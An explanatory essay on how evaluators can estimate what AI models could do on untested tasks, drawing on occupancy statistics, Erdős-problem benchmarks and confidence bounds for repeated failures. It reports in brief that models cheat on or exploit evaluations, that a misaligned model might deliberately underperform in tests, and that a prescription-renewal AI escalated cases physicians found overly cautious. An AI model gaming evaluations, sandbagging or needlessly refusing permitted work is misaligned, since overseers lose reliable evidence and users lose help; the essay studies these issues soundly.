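# Estimating what AI models could do on tasks nobody has tried

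## Why an untried task is not a failed task

In an AI capability evaluation, evaluators test what a model can do by giving it a set of tasks under fixed conditions and recording which attempts succeed. AI companies use the results when they decide how to release a model, and economists use similar evidence to guess which jobs will change. General-purpose models take instructions in ordinary language, so people can ask them for almost anything, and every evaluation covers only a small part of that. Judging what a model could do on the rest is a statistical problem. Ecologists have worked for decades on a closely related problem, judging whether a species lives at a site where nobody has seen it.

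In a 2026 study of AI and the labour market, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared a set of ratings from 2023 with its own data on what people use Claude for. For the ratings, Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues judged, task by task, whether a large language model could at least double the speed of the work. They gave their top rating to the task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies", but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it.

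Law probably accounts for much of that blank. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot, announced in January 2026, in which the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against one developer, Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to figures from the Utah radio station KUER cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Refill requests to an AI system in Utah rose from none to more than two thousand in nine months because the state changed what it would enforce, though this isn't evidence about Claude in particular.

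### Three explanations for a missing success

A model may have no recorded success on a task for any of three reasons. Nobody may have tried the task with the model, which is the case for Claude and drug refills as far as Anthropic can see. Someone may have tried, and the model failed even though it was capable of the task. Or the model may be unable to do it.

An able model can fail for mundane reasons, such as an unlucky run, a missing tool, a badly worded prompt, a budget that ran out halfway, or a safety rule that stopped the work. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months, a small sample in which Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The AI judged renewal inappropriate in 28% of cases, and physicians called 31% of those escalations "overly cautious". The company's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said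 it could tune the system to approve more. Anyone counting completed renewals would score the overly cautious escalations as failures, even though a setting caused them.

Published records are also incomplete because developers do not report every result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published scores in several domains. It did not treat these gaps as evidence of weakness, because outsiders cannot tell whether a model lacks an ability or its developer did not report the result.

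Unlike a failure, a single success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, and later failures don't change that. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the capability. A false success, in which the scorer passes an attempt although the model did not do the task as intended, does not establish it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second International AI Safety Report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Even a real success does not show that the model can do the task reliably, since it may succeed only once in thirty tries, or that it can do the task in messier surroundings than the test provided.

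One failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and repeated failures are stronger evidence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses philosophy's distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully displaying it, to explain that a failed performance does not necessarily mean the competence is missing.

An untried task provides no direct evidence of whether the model can do it. Some untried tasks are easy for the model and some are far beyond it, so any estimate has to rely on other evidence, such as results on similar tasks. If a scoreboard shows zero for both failed and untried tasks, readers can't tell them apart.

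### How much nobody has tried

Anthropic's figures for computer and mathematical occupations show that language models could speed up 94% of tasks, based on the 2023 ratings, while Claude's observed coverage was 33%. Neither number supports treating the 61-point gap as work that Claude could do but that nobody has yet given it.

The ratings reflect language models as they stood in early 2023, which is very old for this field. They also measure speed-up. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time with a model's help is still drafting the contract, so a top rating does not mean that the model could finish the job alone. Finally, the ratings are judgements about what is theoretically possible, and none of them was tested.

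Anthropic's coverage measure counts a task only once work-related use of Claude passes a minimum level. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which a person and the model work together. If people used Claude as a helper on every task in an occupation but never handed one over entirely, coverage would be 50% even though every task had been tried. The measure also leaves out use of other companies' models. Usage depends on law, as in the pharmacy, on cost and habit, and on whether the right software exists and whether a human has to check the output.

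The same caution applies to the lowest scores. Anthropic found zero coverage for 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Their tasks appeared too rarely to meet the minimum, but may still have appeared occasionally. People do sometimes try tasks that raters in 2023 judged out of reach. Such tasks made up 3% of observed Claude usage, though that figure doesn't measure how well Claude did them.

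Deliberate testing also leaves large gaps. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, gathered 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. They used a language model to match the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to two taxonomies, one of work domains and one of skills, which they built from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy. Coverage of skills is higher because one task within a single occupation can draw on several skills, such as finding information and analysing data.

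Those percentages are generous. They equal 13 of the taxonomy's 23 job families and 35 of its 41 skills, which suggests that a single matching task was enough for a whole category to count. The matched examples are also spread very unevenly across the covered categories. Most come from programming and related work, a domain that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management supplied 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues class 88% and 70% of the work in those fields as digital. The study left out single-step tests, such as exam questions, which do cover some of the neglected fields. But a given model may not have been tested on every existing benchmark, so for any one model the untried share will usually be larger than these figures imply.

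Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to benchmark designers favouring tasks that are easy to state and easy to check. Developers also train agents on such tasks, so models may well do better on them than on work that nobody has turned into a test. Selective testing means choosing tasks in a way that is related to whether the model can do them. When this happens, the success rate on tested tasks is a poor guide to the success rate on untested ones.

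### The silent pond

An ecologist listens at a pond for ten minutes on a spring evening and hears no frogs. The pond may be empty, or it may have frogs that stayed quiet because the night was cold or because she walked up. If she records "no frogs" for every silent pond, she will undercount the ponds that have frogs, especially where she listened least. So ecologists distinguish the proportion of ponds that have frogs from the chance that one visit detects frogs where they are present, and they record nothing for a pond that nobody visited.

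The same separation applies to a model and a *task list*, the set of tasks an estimate covers. An *attempt* is one independent run of the model on a task under stated conditions. *Effort* is everything evaluators use to get a success in that attempt: tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), tools, prompts, the agent software around the model, and any extra training. Here, a model is *able* to do a task if it has a non-negligible chance of success at a stated effort. This bar is lower than the one in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, where a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The lower bar suits questions about danger, since one success in fifty may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

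The *share able* is the proportion of tasks on the list that the model can do, like the proportion of ponds with frogs. The *detection probability* is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds if the model can do it.

Take a list of 50 tasks. Suppose that a model is able to do 30 of them and that each attempt at one of those 30 succeeds half the time. The share able is then 60% and the detection probability 50%. An evaluator has money for one attempt at each of 40 tasks, and picks the 40 at random. With luck averaged out, the result looks like this:

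| | Model able | Model not able | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Failure | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Never attempted | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The evaluator sees only the last column. Reporting that the model "can do 12 of 50 tasks" gives 24%, when the true share is 60%. Dividing by the 40 tested tasks gives 30%, which is still only half the true share. Of the 38 tasks without a success, 10 were never tried, 12 were tasks the model could do but failed, and 16 were beyond its ability.

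More attempts help separate the failed tasks that the model can do from those it can't. A second try at the 28 failures would produce roughly 6 new successes, and a third try at the remaining failures would produce roughly 3. How quickly new successes taper off helps in estimating how many of the remaining failures are tasks the model can do. Ecologists' occupancy model uses repeat visits to a pond in the same way. More tries at the same 40 tasks give no direct evidence about the 10 that the evaluator skipped. The table counts 6 of those as within the model's ability only because the evaluator chose tasks at random. If the evaluator had skipped them because they looked hopeless, the right number would probably be lower.

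*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, for instance through better prompts or tools. The pond comparison fits it only partly, because a better microphone makes frogs easier to hear without adding any. Better tools or extra training can raise the detection probability and also bring new tasks within the model's ability, since ability is always defined at a stated level of effort. An estimate of the share of tasks a model is able to do is therefore close to meaningless unless it states the effort. In one cybersecurity test that Barnett and Thiergart cite, new software around the same model raised its first-attempt success rate from 5% to 71%.

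### Who needs the estimate

Evaluators need this distinction when they argue that a model cannot do something dangerous. Such an argument often forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart describe safety cases as often resting on the premise that a model which does not show a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it. That premise is only as reliable as the testing behind it. According to the International AI Safety Report, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. The companies had to act without having demonstrated that the models could give such help.

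Outside reviewers face a similar problem. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that claim. A reviewer of any such argument has to ask, among other things, how likely it is that the models could do work nobody has seen them do.

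People who study evaluations commonly treat test results as lower bounds. A model can do at least what it has done, but how much more it can do is unknown. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because no principled method shows whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. They call for methods to infer "rare or suppressed" capabilities that are hard to bring out in the laboratory.

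The lower-bound view is hard to fault logically, but it gives little guidance for decisions. A task that a model has failed in two hundred careful attempts has the same lower bound as a task nobody has tried, yet nobody should assign the two the same probability of success. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper that takes catastrophic risk seriously, notes that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists". An estimate should therefore give a probability between the lower bound and the worst case, and state how much effort went into testing the task.

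Barnett and Thiergart accept that a 60% score on a standard set of questions supports a prediction of similar performance on other questions from the same set. They also accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse of existing models, provided that the evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. An estimate of what a model can do with the evaluators' level of effort would then be enough to assess misuse. They consider a misaligned model acting on its own harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found or deliberately underperform in tests. A detection probability measured on a cooperative model would be misleading if applied to such a model.

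Forecasters of economic effects use the estimate differently. Anthropic found that the US government's projection of an occupation's employment growth through 2034 was 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of extra observed coverage. The relationship is slight, and there was none with the 2023 feasibility ratings alone. Usage therefore seems the better guide to effects already under way, but it can jump when a rule or a price changes, as it did for prescription renewals in Utah. How far it could jump depends on how much of the untried work models can do.

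## Setting out the tasks, the attempts and the standard of success

Before calculating any statistics, an evaluator has to choose the tasks, decide how often a model must succeed on a task to count as able to do it, and set how much effort is allowed. Each choice can greatly change the share of tasks the model counts as able to do, even if the model stays the same. Mathematics offers unusually clear examples because three teams have recently run AI systems on the same collection of open questions and counted both the failures and the successes. The questions come from the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds, some easy and some famous. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a public website and marks each as open or solved.

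### Choosing the task list

A fixed list of tasks is the simplest choice. It suits comparisons between models because anyone can run any model on the same tasks, but the result covers only those tasks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used a fixed list of 68 conjectures, which Bloom picked from the 652 problems then open on his site.

A random sample from a defined population supports a claim about the whole population. If the pair had drawn 68 of the 652 problems at random and a model had solved 7 of them, they could have estimated that it would solve about 10% of all 652 under the same conditions, give or take 7 percentage points. A random sample is usually the better choice when somebody has already catalogued the population.

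Decision-makers often want a claim about an open-ended domain, such as "research mathematics" or "hacking". Nobody can list all the tasks in such a domain, so there is no total from which to calculate the share a model can do. The evaluator has to pick a list or population of tasks to stand in for the domain and say what it leaves out. Evaluators need other methods to assess abilities that fall outside any list.

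An agent's success rate depends on the list of problems it is given, so its rate on one list is not its rate in mathematics as a whole. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 (2.5%) of the 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The same agent proved 44 (9%) of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

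Lists also change over time, and an evaluator who quietly drops tasks changes the share of tasks that models can do. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, guards against this by recording why each problem is removed or moved and never reusing its number. In one review, its maintainers removed a problem because the answer was already in the literature, and moved four others to a separate set because somebody had solved them in 2026.

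How finely the evaluator divides the work can matter as much as what she includes. Suppose a model can do five of the ten projects on a list, or 50%. The evaluator then splits one of the other five into ten smaller tasks, making 19 tasks in all. If the model can do nine of the smaller tasks, the share it can do rises to 14 of 19, or 74%. If it can do none of them, the share falls to 5 of 19, or 26%.

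This happens in real lists. The nine statements that Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved belong to only seven Erdős problems, because some problems have several parts. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Their own list also splits up a famous problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the list has a separate conjecture for each number. A proof of any one would settle all three, so a single discovery could add 4.4 percentage points to a model's score, more than the 3% total of the best model they tested.

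An evaluator can reduce this problem by setting a rule for the size of a task before testing, or by giving the pieces of each project weights that add up to one. Weights don't make the pieces independent, though. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern the same kind of number set, and Bloom thinks it would be surprising, but possible, for one new insight to resolve all seven.

### How often an able model must succeed

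An able model has a "non-negligible" chance of success on a task, and that phrase needs a number. After giving each model one attempt at each conjecture, Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, some of them with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all its attempts, it solved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Successes | One success in any number of tries | At least two in five | At least half |
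|---|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | Able | Able | Able |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | Able | Able | Able |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | Able | Able | Able |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | Able | Not able | Not able |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | Able | Not able | Not able |

The loosest standard gives 5 of 68 (7%), and the other two give 3 of 68 (4%). Each tally is only an estimate of the model's true chance of success, but the table uses it as the chance itself. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem will solve it at most once in three tries half the time, so Astra may well meet the strictest standard on #548 and #571. The evaluator should define the standard as a chance of success and use the tally as evidence of whether the model meets it.

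One success in any number of tries is the natural standard for an open conjecture, since one correct proof settles it. It also suits a dangerous task that an attacker can easily repeat. But it sets no limit on the number of tries. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that picks every word fragment at random. It has some chance of producing any text, so with enough tries it would count as able to do almost anything that a short text can accomplish. Requiring a minimum chance of success on each try, such as one in fifty, avoids this problem.

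A threshold of two successes in five tries makes sense where a person can check the output quickly and ask again, like a programmer with good automatic tests. A threshold of half is closer to what an employer wants from a tool, though even that is low for work that nobody checks. Harding and Sharadin also think the right threshold depends on the capability, since even one instance of some harmful behaviours may be a concern.

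An evaluator can use more than one threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two, one for tasks on which success is practically impossible and one for tasks that the model solves reliably, with an uncertain band between them. Reporting the share of tasks the model can do at both a low and a high threshold would let both readers concerned with misuse and those concerned with employment use the same tests.

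All these standards define ability for one model on one task. Psychologists who design tests often use the word differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across many tasks, depending on how demanding each task is. This definition helps predict results on untried tasks, but it doesn't give a count of the tasks a model can do.

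### When the model does not try

A threshold doesn't determine how to count attempts in which the model did something other than the task. Suppose a model refuses 12 of 20 requests and succeeds on 6 of the other 8. Its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they are excluded.

Harding and Sharadin's account supports the second figure. They hold that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Without assuming that the model has intentions, they say it tries to do a task when aiming at that task best explains its output. They suggest testing this by changing the input. If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to answer 57 to every question would fail the first check,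 so its correct answer would not count as addition. Evaluators should discard the outputs that fail such checks and measure how reliably the model succeeds in the rest.

The account explains why a model that has learned to refuse hasn't necessarily lost a skill, and why an accidental right answer doesn't demonstrate one. But the input test is hard to apply to a single narrow task. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for very specific capabilities, any change to the input may be relevant. Changing an open conjecture usually produces a different conjecture, so an evaluator would have to read the record of the model's work instead.

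One objection concerns a model that cannot try. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. Philosophers have long raised the same problem against similar accounts of human ability, and Harding and Sharadin accept that it is a problem for theirs. They mention a possible repair, which is to say that a model can do a task if some action practically available to it would typically lead to success. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce it.

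Tying ability to effort removes most of the difficulty in practice. A model that always refuses cannot do the task with prompting alone. If a small amount of extra training ends the refusals and the model then succeeds, it can do the task when the effort includes that training. Evaluators should report the success rate both over all attempts and with refusals excluded, because an attacker who gets around the refusals will get the second rate.

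### How much effort the claim allows

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if *some* set of conditions would bring reliable success. An evaluator could therefore never finish showing that a model lacks a capability, because there would always be another prompt or tool to try. The evaluator can test whether a model lacks a capability if the claim is limited to a stated amount of effort.

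Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 and 72 hours of working time for each conjecture. Within those limits, Astra solved two of the 68 in a single pass, and the other four models solved none. In the same pass, Astra also disproved #1, a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called his "first serious problem", but that took $405 and so did not count. With a limit of $500, Astra would have had three successes.

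The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no model in the institute's study completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures, however many times they repeated the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, also at the institute, warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that many evaluations still use a single restrictive budget, so a low score may reflect the test set-up more than the model's ability.

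How much effort to assume depends on what the estimate is for. A forecast of ordinary use should assume what an ordinary customer would spend, and a safety case should assume at least the resources of the attackers it covers. Besides money and tokens, the claim should name the tools, the prompts, the agent software, any extra training and the number of tries. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against overlooking auxiliary factors that can hold back a competent model's performance. An evaluator cannot check for such factors unless she has written the conditions down.

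### Keeping a log of every attempt

The place to write them down is an attempt log, with one row for each attempt and with the failures kept. Three of Astra's attempts from the first pass would look like this:

| Task | Model version | Effort used | Outcome | Checker | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős #74 | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | $218, 15 hours | Disproof | Lean proof checker | Solved |
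| Erdős #1 | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | $405, 27 hours | Disproof, over the $300 limit | Lean proof checker | Solved |
| Erdős #7 | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | $545 to $572 | No proof | Lean proof checker | Budget ran out |

The third attempt cost more than $300 because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom tracked its spending at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. They had the token counts for every attempt, so they could work out the true costs and apply the $300 limit afterwards. They point out that this correction is imperfect, because Astra had paced its work according to the underestimated costs.

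The checker should have its own column because some successes are false. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A Lean checker rules out most cheating of this kind, but a model may find a correct argument and then fail to express it in Lean.

The reason for stopping matters most when an attempt fails. *h1* (2026), which tests a theorem-proving agent of that name, reports 16 runs on Erdős #125. All 16 ended when a tool timed out and were counted as failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent had already solved #125 using the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those failures aren't evidence that the problem was beyond the model. Adamczewski and Bloom instead excluded any of their extra attempts that a technical fault had cut short. Either rule is defensible, but a reader can't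 tell from the final percentage alone which one the evaluator used.

Published evaluations seldom give this much detail. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models. Only 18.4% of the papers they checked in full text gave the date of the evaluation. Many recent models can be set to reason at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed whether this setting was on. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist.

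### Successes without a count

Many public reports about AI and mathematics list only successes. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers that made substantial use of AI and found 717 records of named open problems, of which 103 were still open. We can't infer from these counts how often AI settles the problems that mathematicians give it, because people tend to write a paper when something has worked, and nobody knows how many problems they tried and dropped.

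Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". The arithmetic takes two lines:

5 successes = 10 attempts × a 50% success rate

5 successes = 1,000 attempts × a 0.5% success rate

The public record is the same in both cases, although one success rate is a hundred times the other. Recording more successes doesn't help to estimate the rate unless someone also counts the attempts.

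Ecologists have the same trouble with records that note where people saw a species but not where they looked and found nothing. Abubakari, Matechou and colleagues (2026) show in *False Positives, False Negatives, and the Detection-Only Problem* that a model can work with such data if it includes prior assumptions, such as that people are more likely to record a species where it is present than where it is absent. Anyone who estimates a success rate from announcements alone likewise has to make an assumption about the unreported attempts, and the estimate will depend heavily on it.

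### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In early 2026, Google DeepMind published *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which reports the total number of problems attempted, so a success rate can be calculated. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker flagged 212 of its answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians found 12 of those too ambiguous to grade and judged 137 of the remaining 200 fundamentally flawed.

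That left 63 correct answers. The success rate depends on what else the evaluator requires of them:

| Standard of success | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| It also addresses the question as intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| It is also apparently new, and settles at least part of the problem | 5 | 0.7% |
| It is apparently new and settles the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

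The top figure is about thirty times the bottom one, though the model and its answers are the same. Most of the drop comes at the second line. Fifty answers were valid but mathematically meaningless, because they relied on a reading Erdős had not intended. Eight of the remaining 13 matched solutions already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of those in the literature and had apparently worked out the other three independently. Feng and colleagues first counted nine new solutions, but a final check of the literature and the wording reduced the number to five. They considered none of the five substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

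Even with every problem counted, the run doesn't yield a clear success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects that the figure of 13 out of 700 combines new proofs with old ones that the agent located, and that the 700 problems were open only according to the website's labels. The mathematicians also graded only the answers that Aletheia's checker had passed, so they would have missed any correct answers among the 488 it rejected. The 9% is therefore a minimum for technically correct answers. Readers can work this out because Feng and colleagues published the number of answers at each stage.

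### How evaluators pick tasks

A complete log is still misleading if its tasks are a lopsided selection. Evaluators usually have sensible reasons for testing selectively. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason so many of the counted results in mathematics involve Lean. They also test for capabilities they fear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers domains critical to national security and public safety, which are a small and unusual part of what people ask models to do. Evaluators also look for tasks near the edge of what models can do, because a test that all models pass or all models fail can't be used to tell them apart.

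A cost comparison by Tsoukalas and colleagues shows how upward bias can arise. After their most capable agent had solved nine Erdős statements, they ran a simpler agent on the same nine, and it solved all of them. This was a reasonable way to compare costs, but 9 out of 9 would be a badly biased estimate of the share of statements the simpler agent could solve, because a closely related system had already solved every statement in the test. The comparison left out the other 344 statements, which the stronger agent had failed to solve.

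Adamczewski and Bloom's list has the opposite bias. Bloom chose the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting, so Astra's 3% is probably well below what it would score across all 652 open problems. If it could solve one in ten of the 587 problems he left out, it would solve about 9% of the whole catalogue, three times its benchmark score. Nobody can tell from the benchmark whether one in ten is the right figure. Corrections for selective testing exist, but they depend on knowing how the evaluator chose the tasks, so the records should also include the reason for choosing each one.

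## What repeated failure on one task shows

If a model fails a task in ten attempts out of ten, an evaluator can work out from that count alone how high the model's success rate might still be. To work out how probable it is that the model can do the task, she also has to say how probable she thought it was before the first attempt.

### How high the success rate could still be

If a model succeeds at a task with probability r, then n independent attempts will all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. A model that succeeds half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row. For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, the chance is 35%, so ten failures are little reason to reject a success rate of 10%.

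Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce an unbroken run of failures less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they keep is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms shows that r is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small r, the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations on more than 30 patients without a death.

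| Failures in a row | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | Just over 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | Just over 0.1% |

If a model counts as able when it succeeds on at least 2% of tries, an evaluator needs 149 straight failures to conclude with 95% confidence that it isn't able. Ruling out rarer successes takes far more failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight sets of safety test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. Even if a model produced nothing harmful on any of those 2,100, an evaluator couldn't conclude with the same confidence that its rate of harmful answers is below 0.1%.

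The upper bound is a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Taking this into account, the researchers were 95% sure the new agent's risk was below 0.11%, and their best estimate was 0.022%.

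Such prior information matters most when there are few attempts. Statisticians have several standard starting assumptions that are meant to be neutral. Winkler and colleagues found that after ten failures, the choice among such assumptions can put the 95% limit anywhere from nearly zero to 24%.

### Testing a claim of absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) applies the same reasoning to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In its one-sided test, the evaluator picks a threshold, such as 1%, and assumes that the model's success rate is at least that high. She rejects this assumption only if so few successes would be improbable at that rate. For a 1% threshold, she can conclude that the rate is lower after 299 attempts with no successes, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

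A test is underpowered if it has too few attempts to reach a conclusion that is true. With 50 attempts, no result could show that the rate is below 1%, because a model at exactly 1% would fail all 50 of them 61% of the time. Even 299 attempts can be too few. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in 26% of such tests, and the evaluator could not then conclude that its rate is below 1%. If she plans 473 attempts and allows one success, the chance of missing that conclusion falls to 8%.

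Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Their abstract does not name the evaluations. Ten attempts at a task would certainly be too few to support a claim that the success rate is below 1%.

They also offer a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every attempt and stops as soon as it is strong enough. It builds on an older method, the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator divides the probability of the results so far at one success rate, say 1%, by their probability at a lower rate, say 0.1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. If the ratio falls to 0.05, she stops and concludes that the success rate is below 1%. If it rises far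 enough, she stops and concludes the opposite.

For a model that never succeeds, this example ends after 332 attempts, 30% fewer than the 473 the fixed test requires. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. The saving is relative to a fixed test that leaves room for an occasional success. No sequential method can clear a model at the 1% threshold with fewer than 299 failures, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would produce a shorter run of failures more than 5% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that sequential tests can also be harder to reproduce, because the stopping point depends on the results.

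The more capabilities an evaluator tests, the more likely she is to wrongly clear at least one by chance. Suppose a model has a 1% success rate on each of 20 dangerous tasks. If she runs 299 attempts on each, she will wrongly clear at least one task about 64% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error allowance by 20, which raises the number of failures needed on each task from 299 to 597. The Simes correction is less strict. It compares the strongest result with one-twentieth of the allowance, the next strongest with two-twentieths, and so on. But it relies on assumptions about how the results are related, and in its basic form it shows only that at least one of the rates is below the threshold.

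An evaluator who clears the model only if it passes all 20 tests doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests. A model with a dangerous capability would be cleared only if the test for that capability missed it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### How probable it is that the model is able

An upper bound of 26% does not show whether the model can do the task at all. To estimate the probability that it can, the evaluator needs two more numbers. The first is ψ (psi), the probability before any attempt that the model can do the task. She might base this on the share of similar tasks the model can do. The second is the detection probability p, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the model can do the task.

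Imagine 1,000 similar tasks, with ψ = 0.3 and p = 0.2. The model is able to do 300 of them, and it will fail five attempts in a row on 0.8^5, or 33%, of those, which is about 98 tasks. It will also fail five times on each of the 700 tasks it can't do. Of the 798 tasks with five failures, then, 98 are within its ability, or 12%. The general formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

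Probability able after n failures = ψ(1 − p)^n / [ψ(1 − p)^n + 1 − ψ]

With ψ = 0.3 throughout, the formula gives:

| Failures in a row | p = 0.02 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.005 | Below 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.05 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

Five failures are strong evidence that a model can't do a task if an able model would succeed on half its tries, but almost no evidence if it would succeed on only one in fifty, because an able model would then usually fail five times too. Each failure multiplies the odds that the model is able by 1 − p, where p is an able model's chance of success on each try, so the evidence builds up slowly when p is small.

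The starting estimate, ψ, matters as much. With p = 0.2 and five failures, a ψ of 0.1 gives a probability of 4%, and a ψ of 0.7 gives 43%. For a task nobody has attempted, n is 0 and the formula returns the starting estimate unchanged.

Using the upper bound from the earlier calculation as p always gives a misleading answer, although it looks like a cautious choice. The upper bound is by definition the rate at which the whole run of failures has a 5% chance, so with ψ = 0.3 the formula would return 2% after one, ten or a hundred failures. A high p makes each failure look more informative than it is, so an evaluator who wants to be cautious about danger should choose a low one.

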